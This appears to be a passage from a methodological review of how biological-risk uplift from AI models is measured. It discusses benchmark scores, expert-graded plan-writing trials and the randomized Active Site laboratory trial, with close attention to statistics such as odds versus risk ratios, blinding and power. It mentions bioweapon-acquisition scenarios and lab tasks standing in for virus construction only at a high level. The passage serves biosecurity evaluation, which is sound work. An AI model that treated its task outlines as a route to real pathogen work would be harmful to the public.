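The ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each of them usually did one long task, either with AI or without it, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. People working with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People working without AI had to avoid even the AI summaries in search results.

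Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), not success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.4 and a risk difference of about 12 percentage points. The odds ratio and risk ratio are fairly close here because both success rates are low. If novices without AI had been right 50% of the time, the same odds ratio would have meant a rise to 81%, a risk ratio of only 1.6.

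The AI group did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it. The exception was a long design task, on which the AI group scored 53.4% and the control group 58.2%, not a statistically significant difference. Everyone doing that task had the published paper it was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this left AI with less to add. Uplift measured on a benchmark therefore depends on what the organisers give the control group.

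Expert scores were available for four benchmarks, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. On the VCT, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The exception was a test of general molecular biology, where the experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%. The experts had at most half an hour per question, while the novices had what Zhang and colleagues call "ample time", so some of the novices' advantage may have come from working longer. Because the experts had no AI, the comparison also doesn't show how well experts would do with it.

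Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. Novices may have rejected correct advice or failed to ask for it. Most (83.1%) tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models.

On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a difficult general test from which the study took some questions, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working with a model over time improves results on open-ended problems. The evidence for this is weak, because they ended this public benchmark early after participants found questions online.

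The study gives strong evidence that AI helped these novices answer difficult questions. Its evidence about novices in general is weaker because only ten people answered most of the written benchmarks. The study also does not measure process reliability. Zhang and colleagues recorded each person's best guess at regular intervals and found that scores usually improved over time with AI and hardly changed without it. But those guesses are successive drafts of one answer, so they show progress within an attempt, not whether the person would succeed again from a fresh start.

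### The user's wording

Evaluators usually repeat a question in exactly the same words, but real users word it differently. An expert might describe a failed experiment precisely, while a novice might leave out an important detail or build a mistaken assumption into the question. A model could answer the expert's version consistently and still get the novice's version wrong every time.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) analysed the conversations that participants had with AI models during the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and they handled poorly written prompts much less well. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a new trial with 2026 models could find greater uplift.

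That conclusion is a prediction, since better advice helps only if people follow it and can carry it out. Old conversations are also an imperfect test of new models, because a participant who received a better first answer would have asked different questions afterwards, and those questions aren't in the transcripts. But the finding weakens one explanation of the trial's result, that hands-on skill was the only obstacle and better advice would have made no difference.

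Consistency across wordings needs its own measure because repeated runs of the same wording cannot reveal it. Suppose a question has five equally common wordings, and a model is always right with three of them and always wrong with the other two. An evaluator who uses one wording will record either 100% or 0% accuracy, with perfect consistency in both cases. A user who asks once has a 60% chance of a correct answer. If the first wording fails, rephrasing the question might help, but repeating it will not.

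To measure this, an evaluator can collect several wordings of each question, preferably from real novices, and run each wording several times. The share of questions that the model gets right with every wording corresponds to pass^k. The gap in accuracy between expert and novice wordings shows how much the model's accuracy depends on how well the user asks. If the gap is large, AI may make people who ask good questions reliable but do little for everyone else, which widens the differences between people. A model that handles poor prompts well could raise the success rate of the weakest users even if its score on expert-worded questions stayed the same.

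An evaluator has to test prompts with different levels of detail, because the most expert prompt may not produce the highest score. Lee and colleagues gave their agents prompts with increasing amounts of biological information, to imitate users with increasing knowledge. The extra information improved results on some tasks, but many models appeared to do worse on one task. Lee and colleagues think the added details did not address the agents' mistakes.

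### What high and low scores can establish

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk evaluations of eight AI developers in June 2025 and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They object that models soon reach the top of most public benchmarks, after which a high score is hard to interpret. Some questions are also artificial. One set asks a model to find errors inserted into published instructions, when a real actor could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg consider the VCT more informative because it concerns practical problems, but it cannot test physical skill or access to a laboratory.

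The laboratory trial supports part of this objection. Models had strong benchmark scores by mid-2025, yet 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the control group completed the main sequence of tasks. METR says this result surprised many experts.

Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do. Liu and colleagues had an older OpenAI model write code for a real laboratory robot, while an assistant passed back any error messages. All three experiments worked, a higher success rate than in simulation, where the model did not always check its own work. However, the robot handled the liquids and the code errors came with written messages, whereas a novice working by hand may get no warning of a mistake.

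Ho and Berg reply to the sceptics that a low score is a good sign that a model provides little uplift, since a model that cannot answer practical questions is unlikely to guide someone through practical work. A high score leaves the risk uncertain. By 2025, models were scoring too well for benchmarks to help to rule out the risk, and Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

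Whether a low score is reassuring also depends on consistency. A model that always answers the same 20 of 100 questions correctly still scores 20% after ten tries at each. A model with a 20% chance on every question has the same average, but in ten tries it will answer about 89% of the questions correctly at least once. If an actor can retry and recognise success, a low average is reassuring only if pass@k is also low. The evaluator must also check that refusals, poor prompts or missing tools did not cause the low score. The VCT can no longer provide this reassurance about the leading models, which now outscore every expert who has taken it.

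## Scoring written plans in trials with human participants

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes its automated benchmarks for the most serious biological risks as largely saturated. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on red-teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous help, and on trials in which people wrote plans with and without the model. These trials produce an expert's grade for each written plan. Converting that grade into a chance of success requires assumptions that can change the estimate several-fold.

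### How the trials work

Everyone in a plan-writing trial gets the same task and deadline. The organisers often remove the AI system's safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Experts grade the plans without knowing which participants had AI, to keep their expectations about AI from affecting the grades. An expert might still recognise a chatbot's prose, so organisers can test the blinding by asking graders to guess which group each plan came from.

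Gupta and colleagues collected plans from 527 teams across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, in one of the largest studies of this kind. About 140 of the teams worked on biology. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or organised crime graded each plan independently. If their scores differed by 3 points on an 11-point scale, or their probability estimates differed by 30 percentage points, another expert also graded the plan.

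Some teams planned with AI from the start and others planned without it. A crossover group planned without AI on the first day and revised the same plans with AI on the second. This design let Gupta and colleagues measure separately how much AI helps teams write a plan from scratch and how much it helps them improve an existing one. But no team revised its plan without AI, so some of any improvement in the second measurement could come from the extra day.

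Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if, in both comparisons, a score rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of its possible range. They found material uplift in the radiological scenario and none in the biological one. Their rule is strict, because a model that helped people write plans from scratch but did not improve existing plans would not meet it.

### From no detectable effect to a large one

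RAND's 2024 red-team study was an early trial of this design. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND randomly assigned 15 small teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. Experts found no significant difference in how viable the two groups' plans were. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. With only 15 teams, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

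OpenAI's trial of the same year had 100 participants, half biologists with doctorates and half students. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts with GPT-4 than for experts with the internet alone, and 0.25 points higher for students. Neither difference was statistically significant.

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported a much larger gap. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

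| Group | Average rubric score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 points | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 points | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.53 |

Anthropic's trial was the only human uplift trial listed when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI developers on safety, compared seven developers in July 2025. Anthropic presents its result as an important update to RAND's earlier finding of no effect, because models had improved so much since 2023. Safeguards may also explain part of the difference, since RAND's participants used models with safeguards in place and sometimes met refusals, whereas Anthropic had removed Claude's.

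The ratio of 2.53 compares average grades, so it shows a large uplift in the quality of plans. It isn't a risk ratio, and it doesn't mean that people with Opus 4 were two and a half times as likely to write a workable plan. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. If a workable plan is one without a critical failure, the success rate was zero in every group, so the risk difference was zero and the risk ratio was undefined.

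The size of the gap in quality is also uncertain. Anthropic does not define the ± figures where it reports the scores. They may be standard deviations, which describe how much individuals differed. In that case, assuming nine people in each group, the 38-point gap between the Opus 4 group and the control group has a 95% margin of error of roughly 12 points. If they are standard errors, the margin is roughly 36 points, and the true gap could be close to zero.

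Scores from different trials are comparable only if the graders use the same rubric. Deloitte updated its rubric after Anthropic's previous trial, which tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic restated that model's uplift as 1.53 under the new version.

### Trials with experts in 2026

Anthropic has since switched its trial participants from novices to trained biologists. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique by outside reviewers, says this is because Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. Its assessments now focus on whether a model can replace expert researchers or make them much faster.

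In one series of trials, people with doctoral-level expertise wrote a step-by-step protocol for a difficult laboratory task. Deloitte's rubric listed 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic gives these averages for the groups that had AI:

| Model | Time allowed | Rubric score | Critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |
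| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |

The group using the newest model did not write the best plans. However, critical failures fell with each extra day the groups had, and Anthropic acknowledges that the unequal deadlines may explain some of the differences. Comparing these three groups therefore cannot separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more time. A fairer method would compare each AI group with a control group that had the same deadline, and then compare the uplifts.

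The two measures can also move by different amounts. Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, the rubric score hardly changed, but the number of critical failures fell by about a fifth, an improvement that the score alone would barely show.

Anthropic repeated the protocol trial for Claude Mythos Preview and ran a separate trial about catastrophic scenarios. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the system card, participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, fewer than with any of the three earlier models, but nobody produced a complete protocol. In the trial about catastrophic scenarios, graders judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

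A smaller trial tested whether AI could help experts with original work. Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists with doctorates up to 20 hours over three days to propose new biological workflows, with one group using Claude and the other using only the internet. The Claude group scored about twice as high. Anthropic had stated in advance that it would look for a significant difference between the groups and for at least some participants who fully succeeded. The trial did not meet the second condition, because graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

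### The Beam trial

The trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* compared Beam with Kimi K3 instead of with the internet. Each group had ten novices with no scientific or technical degree, who had five hours to write a protocol for a high-consequence task. The organisers hid the models behind aliases, so the participants did not know which one they had.

Experts drew up 14 pass-or-fail indicators, weighted by importance, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how far the protocol got through the stages in the correct order. A real procedure stops at the first stage that fails, so someone who gets the first stage wrong but describes the last few perfectly earns points for the indicators but little or nothing for progress. To keep the rubric from becoming a hazard itself, the experts left out several key indicators, so even a perfect score would not show that a protocol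 was complete.

The average score was 6.6 points with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam. Eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten with Beam. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without this person, the Kimi K3 average would be about 1.1 points, and the gap would shrink from 6.2 points to 0.7. If this person had swapped groups with someone who scored zero with Beam and written an equally good plan, Beam would have had the higher average.

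Beam's developer, Reflection, sees "a slight observed relative safety advantage" for Beam in these results. It adds that, given the small sample and the outlier, it can conclude only that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The design doesn't support even that conclusion, because there was no internet-only group to measure uplift against. Still, nobody can score below zero, so Kimi K3 could have raised its group's average by at most 6.6 points over internet access alone, and Beam by at most 0.4.

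The average score may be the wrong measure if the threat model involves many novices, because one person in ten writing a far better plan than everyone else could matter more than the nine failures. The trial can't show whether Kimi K3 caused that person's success, since they might have done as well with Beam or a search engine.

### How a grade becomes a probability

A rubric average gives partial credit, so it measures how much of a plan is right. Under a critical-failure rule, a plan fails if it contains any error that would make the whole attempt fail. The two methods can rank plans in opposite orders. For example, a plan for a ten-step process that is perfect in nine steps but has a fatal error in the tenth might average 90% on a rubric, while a plan that is mediocre throughout but has no fatal error might average 70%, even though only the second plan could work.

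The average number of critical failures per plan is closer to what matters, but it doesn't determine how many plans have none. Suppose a rubric lists 20 possible critical failures and a group averages four per plan. If every participant has an independent 20% chance of making each error, only about 1% of plans will have none. If half the group make eight errors each and the other half make none, the average is still four, but 50% of plans will have none. Organisers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the number of plans without a critical failure alongside the average.

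Grading mistakes add up under this rule, as they do over repeated benchmark runs. If a grader wrongly marks 5% of sound steps as fatal, a flawless ten-step plan has only a 60% chance of passing.

Graders can also estimate the probability of success. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, they did this for each stage and for the whole plan. Technical and operational experts' estimates were averaged separately. For biology plans written with AI, the lower of the two average estimates that an attack would get as far as delivering a weapon was 7%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are projections, because nobody carried out the plans. The ratings are most useful for comparing groups, since a grader who is too generous to everyone will still tend to rate a better plan above a worse one.

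*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) proposes a calculation that could replace most of this judgement, and applies it to instructions written by a model. The calculation treats each step as an independent Bernoulli trial, an event that succeeds or fails with a fixed probability, and multiplies the steps' probabilities to get the chance that the whole attempt succeeds. A program estimates each step's probability from the success rate of the 20 most similar items in a collection of past results. The MOCET score then weights the chance of success by the expected harm.

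Multiplication makes long processes look very hard. With ten unnamed steps that each have a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or 35%. This holds only if an error in one step has no connection with errors in the others. Here are four groups of plans in which the average step is right 90% of the time:

| How the errors are spread | Plans with all ten steps right |
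|---|---|
| Each step has an independent 90% chance of being right | 35% |
| Half of the authors get every step right, and the rest get each step right 80% of the time | 55% |
| 90% of plans are right throughout and 10% are wrong throughout | 90% |
| The same step is wrong in every plan | 0% |

A rubric that gives equal credit for each step would award all four groups an average of 90%.

Errors in real plans are probably linked, because a careful author tends to do well at every step and a confused one tends to do badly at most of them. Multiplying the average probabilities for each step assumes independence, so it would understate the chance that the whole plan is right, and therefore the risk. In the example, the true chance would lie somewhere between 35% and 90%. If authors have limited time, however, multiplication may overstate the chance of a sound plan, because each hour spent on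 one step leaves less for the others.

The bottom row of the table is a particular concern when everyone uses the same model. If the model is always wrong about one step and users trust it, all their plans will fail at that step, however good the rest is. An analyst who used the 90% average for every step would overestimate the success rate, and would need to give that step its own probability of zero to get the right answer. The success rate can also change suddenly, since a new model that corrects the one mistake would raise it from zero to 100% while raising the average score by only ten points.

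An error in the average step probability also grows with every step. An analyst who assumes 90% per step when the truth is 81% will calculate a 35% chance of success for ten steps instead of 12%. Kim and Potluri describe their method as robust because a deviation of about 10% in the step probabilities changes the final score by only about 1%, but that calculation is for steps that vary around a known average.

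Kim and Potluri compared their results with ratings from two people with doctoral-level training. For one set of instructions, the calculation gave a 1.18% chance of success and the human raters gave 16.5%, about 14 times as much. For another, the calculation gave 0.82% and the raters gave 0.5%. Linked errors, generous raters, or poor estimates for the individual steps could explain the first gap, and there is no record of real attempts to show which explanation is right. Kim and Potluri say the score should be read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

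### Correcting a plan after a failure

Participants never find out what would have gone wrong with their plans. They can revise on paper until the deadline, then receive a single final grade. Someone doing the actual work might notice that a step had failed, work out why and try again.

Noticing and fixing failures can matter more than the quality of the first draft. Suppose each of the ten independent steps has a 90% chance of success, and the person notices every failure and can repeat the step once with the same chance of success. Each step now succeeds 99% of the time, and the chance of completing all ten rises from 35% to 90%. If the person notices only half of the failures, it rises to 57%. If the failures come from a mistaken belief that the person never questions, repeating the step doesn't help and the chance stays at 35%. AI could help someone notice a failure, diagnose it or choose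 what to change, but a trial that ends when participants submit their plans doesn't measure that help.

The MOCET calculation leaves out even more. Kim and Potluri assume that the user cannot check facts, does not ask follow-up questions and does not choose the best of several answers. These assumptions make success look less likely than it would be for a persistent user. They also assume that correct information is enough, which makes success look more likely, since people can fail at the physical work even with perfect instructions. Nobody has measured which error is larger. Anthropic also uses a probabilistic model to translate trial results into real-world uplift and says it is not sure how well the two correspond.

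Organisers could tell participants where their plan first fails and let them revise it. With a dangerous task, graders would be teaching people how to correct a dangerous plan, so this design is suitable only for a surrogate task.

### What one plan per person can show about reliability

Participants in these trials usually submit one plan each, so the results can't show whether anyone would write a sound plan every time. The crossover group in the study by Gupta and colleagues submitted twice, but the second plan was a revision of the first rather than a fresh attempt.

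Gupta and colleagues test what they call reliability by averaging the graders' estimates of each plan's chance of success and comparing the result with the record of real past attempts. That average describes the whole set of plans and doesn't show whether any one participant could succeed again.

To measure how reliably someone plans, organisers would need to set several different tasks of similar difficulty and count how many each person got right. Repeating the same task would not help much, because people could copy their first plan. At two days per plan, three plans from each of 20 people would take 120 days of participants' time, plus the grading.

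An attacker also may not need to plan reliably. A sound plan can be reused, so one may be enough if the author can tell it from a flawed one. For planning, success within a budget is therefore often the more relevant measure, and that budget could include discarded drafts. Process reliability depends mainly on whether someone can repeatedly carry out the same plan successfully, which a written plan can't show.

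In a small group, one participant can substantially change even the average result. In a group of nine, one person who scores 90% instead of zero raises the average by ten points. Organisers can publish every participant's score, as Reflection did for Beam, so that readers can see whether a gap comes from the whole group or from one person. They can also recruit more people. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 urge Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with human participants. Larger trials would narrow the uncertainty about how much AI improves people's plans, but participants would need to repeat tasks to show how consistently any one person can produce a good plan.

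## Running a laboratory trial

To find out whether AI helps novices do the physical work that a plan-writing trial leaves out, researchers have to put them in a laboratory and examine what they produce. Active Site, an American research non-profit, ran the largest trial of this kind in the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Other evaluators could copy much of its design, although its main result shows that a careful trial can still be too small to settle the question.

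### 153 novices, five tasks, eight weeks

The 153 participants came from the Boston area and could work for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI (77 people). The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and could consult several at once. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

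Every participant worked on five tasks: measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of a genetic molecule in a sample. Together, the tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues call the middle three tasks the core sequence, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three. For safety, the researchers used only low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically separate, so that they did not form one working process.

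Participants received a goal for each task and had to find a procedure themselves, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and work out how to use the equipment. Safety officers supervised them but gave no technical advice. Participants could make as many attempts as time allowed.

These people were new to laboratory work, but they were not typical of the public. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Those who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100. People with higher scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells, but previous biology experience made no clear difference.

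### Keeping the comparison fair

Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before randomization, so both groups started with the same instruction. The control group worked on laptops and a network that blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, because other users could have given them the kind of help a chatbot gives. Neither group was supposed to study the tasks at home. In a survey at the end, four of the 76 people in the control group reported using AI at some point, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four did not change any conclusion.

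Participants inevitably knew which group they were in, but the people who scored their work did not. Each participant labelled samples with a secret code. Two coordinators, who had no part in the scoring or the analysis, collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before anyone assessed them. An independent statistician randomized the participants, and the laboratory staff could not see the group assignments.

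Blinded scoring cannot remove the effect of participants' own expectations. By the last week, the control group had become more convinced that AI would have helped them, which could have reduced their motivation. There is little sign that it did, as the two groups reported similar effort and frustration. The AI group's opinion of AI fell over the same weeks.

Hong and colleagues also registered the main outcome publicly before participants began. Without that record, readers could not rule out that the researchers had looked at a dozen outcomes and then chosen the most interesting as the main one. They registered the detailed statistical plan during the trial, before anyone had matched the results to the groups.

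### Changing a rule before unblinding

Few trials go entirely to plan, and Hong and colleagues changed theirs in four ways. Participants had to pass a liquid-measuring task before starting the others, but on the second day it was clear that many would not pass it soon. The researchers therefore added a lower standard for moving on, and let everyone continue after ten days. They also reduced the amount of product required for a partial success on another task, before anyone had submitted a sample. After the trial, they adopted a lower threshold for producing the virus because of the limited supplies. Finally, they replaced the planned statistical test, which is unreliable when successes are rare.

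Changes like these would be worrying if the researchers could see which group each result came from. In an invented trial with 100 people in each group, suppose that the original threshold gives this result and that the researchers are considering two lower ones:

| Threshold | Control group successes | AI group successes | Total that a blinded researcher sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 | 20 |
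| Lower version A | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Lower version B | 28 | 23 | 51 |

A researcher who could see the middle columns could choose a threshold to show that AI helps, makes no difference or does harm. Blinding prevents this because the researcher sees only the last column and can't tell which threshold would favour either group.

Blinding does not guarantee that the new threshold is sensible, because researchers could lower a standard equally for both groups until success meant very little. Hong and colleagues set the new threshold at what their own staff could achieve, which gave them an outside reference for the change. Evaluators who need to amend a criterion can record the date, the reason and who knew what at the time, and can report the results under both versions. A change made during a trial needs particular care because it may alter what participants do next, as the new rule for moving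 on did in this trial.

### The results

On the main outcome, the AI group did slightly worse than the control group:

| Outcome | Internet only | AI and internet | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |

The interval in the top row is very wide, from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The risk difference is more informative. It was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, so a large absolute gain on this outcome is unlikely. "The trial found no uplift" is therefore a poor summary, because although there was no sign of uplift in completing the core sequence, the results are compatible with a modest increase.

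The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. Its largest lead was 13.6 points, in growing cells, and its other three leads were about four to six points. It trailed by about three points on the fifth task. None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants.

The p-value for growing cells was 0.059, close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and it was 0.025 among people who attended nearly every session. Both come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI. Tests that also allowed for harm would roughly double both values, raising the lower one to about 0.05. Hong and colleagues also did not adjust for testing four tasks separately. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be up to 19%. The result for growing cells is a good reason to test that task again, but it is weak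 evidence on its own.

The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, counting anyone who never succeeded as having taken the full period of about 53 days. Part of the gap therefore comes from more people in the AI group succeeding, so it does not mean that a typical successful person saved six days.

Few people achieved the harder outcomes, so Hong and colleagues also looked at how far each person got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. (A summary by Active Site gives 16 out of 17, presumably because it counts the steps differently.) The steps are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, which would almost never happen by chance. Anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has also passed the first three, so if a few more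 people in the AI group start a task and get halfway, that group will be ahead at every step up to that point.

A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. The AI group had a higher rate of partial success, as Hong and colleagues had defined it in advance, on three tasks, and both groups had a rate of about 13% on the fourth.

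The records of how people used AI suggest why they might have made more progress without finishing more often. On one task, the AI group submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group but were no quicker to submit a correct one, because the models often gave wrong answers about what was needed. AI seems to have helped people more with starting than with the details that decided whether the work succeeded.

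The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so the result didn't come from people ignoring the models. But use varied greatly, and 40% of the group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. When asked what had helped most, both groups chose YouTube over any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

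### Why the pooled estimate points the other way

The trial's main result is a risk ratio of 0.79, and its pooled analysis gives a risk ratio of 1.42. These results do not contradict each other.

The main result depends on only nine participants who finished. If two more members of the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, and the ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 1.18. Active Site explains that finishing requires success at every core task, so the chances of success at each task multiply together and few participants finish. The pooled analysis uses every participant's results on all five tasks, 765 in total. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks.

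The two figures also measure different things. The ratio of 1.42 is a prediction for a new group of people attempting a new task of the same general kind. For the core sequence, the same statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is the estimate to compare with 0.79. It is higher than 0.79 because the model uses partial pooling, which draws the estimate for each task towards the pattern across all the tasks. The other tasks have more influence on an estimate when the task has few successes.

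Partial pooling is reasonable if AI helps similarly across tasks, but it can mislead if AI helps with some tasks and hinders others. Hong and colleagues tried several versions of the model and got similar pooled results, although the estimates for individual tasks differed. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered one. Under the model, there is about a 14% probability that AI has no benefit or hinders performance on a typical task.

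The intervals around 0.79 and 1.42 happen to have the same upper limit, 2.62, so a quoted 2.62 could belong to either. Active Site gives a range of 0.69 to 2.4 for the average novice. This is the model's interval for the core sequence, and it is considerably narrower than the interval from the raw counts.

### Too few successes

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power. They assumed completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, so they needed about 75 people in each group.

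The researchers got to 18.8% by assuming that about 59% of the control group would succeed at assembling DNA, 53% at growing cells and 42% at producing the virus. Those rates multiply to only 13%, but the researchers expected that people who did well at one task would tend to do well at the others. They were right about this, since five members of the control group completed all three tasks, and only one or two would have if success at one task were unrelated to success at the others. Their assumption about growing cells was also close to the actual rate of 55%. The other two assumptions were much too optimistic, as only about 18% of the control group succeeded at assembling DNA and about 12% at producing the virus. Experts and forecasters who predicted the result also expected too many people to finish.

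The success rate in the control group was 6.6%. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to 12.3%, a trial of this size would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect (its statistical power). The effect that Hong and colleagues had planned for corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.9. Even for an odds ratio of 3, which would raise the rate to 17.4%, the power was only 73%.

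Five people in the control group succeeded, so the AI group would have needed 13 successes, about 2.6 times the control group's rate, for a statistically significant result. A trial would need around 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. That group size is uncertain because five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%.

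Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies, to better estimate the control group's success rate, and longer trials, so that more people have time to finish. An evaluator could also choose a main outcome that more people reach, such as the furthest step completed, although this would be further from what the threat model describes. This trial's control group provides the first good estimate of what novices can do with the internet alone, which makes the next trial easier to plan.

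### What the eight weeks measured

The trial measured whether participants succeeded within a time budget of up to 156 hours in the laboratory. The main result counts a participant who succeeded on the first attempt the same as one who succeeded on the sixth, so it provides little information about per-attempt success, although the researchers did record attempts. It provides no information about process reliability, because nobody who had completed a task had to do it again. The closest thing to a reliability test was the requirement of three satisfactory rounds in a row for growing cells, but those rounds were part of a single success.

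Participants also had less time for some tasks than for others. They could not start the last task until session 23, and could not try to produce the virus until they had succeeded at growing cells. Someone who was slow at growing cells therefore had less time for the virus, even if AI would have helped them greatly with it. Participants also had to divide their time among tasks. If AI encouraged them to start more tasks, as the step data suggest, it might have left them less time for each. That could produce more progress without more completions, but the trial was not designed to test this.

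This is roughly the right quantity for a threat model in which an untrained person has a few months and needs one success. However, a committed person could put in much more time than eight weeks of part-time sessions. The effect of a longer trial is hard to predict. More of the control group would succeed, which tends to shrink the risk ratio, but the AI group might also use its head start to finish tasks it had only begun.

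Because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and kept the tasks separate, the trial did not test whether AI helps people obtain equipment and materials or combine the tasks into one project. They also simplified some of the tasks. A real project could be harder for everyone, and AI might help either more or less with the parts the trial left out than with the parts it tested.

The AI models available to participants also changed during the trial. It began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. The result is an average over the models the AI group used, mostly from the first half of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, because models improve, people get better at using them, and developers build specialised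 tools on top of them.

### The Los Alamos pilot

In an earlier and far smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to do a single three-day exercise, making harmless bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten had internet access, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Each person could make two attempts.

The results depend on what counts as success. One person in each group completed all three days but had no detectable protein in the final sample.

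| Outcome | Internet only | AI and internet | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Protein confirmed at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 |
| Protein confirmed within two attempts | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

Romero-Severson and colleagues emphasise completion, but they define a successful outcome as detection of the protein. By that definition, the groups differ by only one person in both rows. Even the largest gap, three people against one, would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if AI made no difference. The ratio falls when people get a second attempt. It usually falls with a larger budget, but with numbers this small the fall could also be chance.

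Second attempts are also hard to interpret because an expert offered help to participants who were stuck, which could include advice on how to question the AI. This was meant to let everyone experience as much of the exercise as possible, which makes sense for a pilot. But more of the participants who were failing were in the control group, so the help could have narrowed the gap between the groups. Only the work that participants did before receiving any help is comparable with the unassisted work in the Active Site trial.

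The pilot's observations may be its most useful result. An earlier version of the set-up used a model with vision and voice, and its instructions often included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. Volunteers also found the voice distracting. The o1 model seemed to avoid the button problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should focus more on describing how AI changes what people do and less on statistical significance. Observation can reveal a mechanism that no success rate would show, but it can't replace a large comparison, because an observer who watches a novice succeed with AI doesn't know whether the same novice would have succeeded without it.

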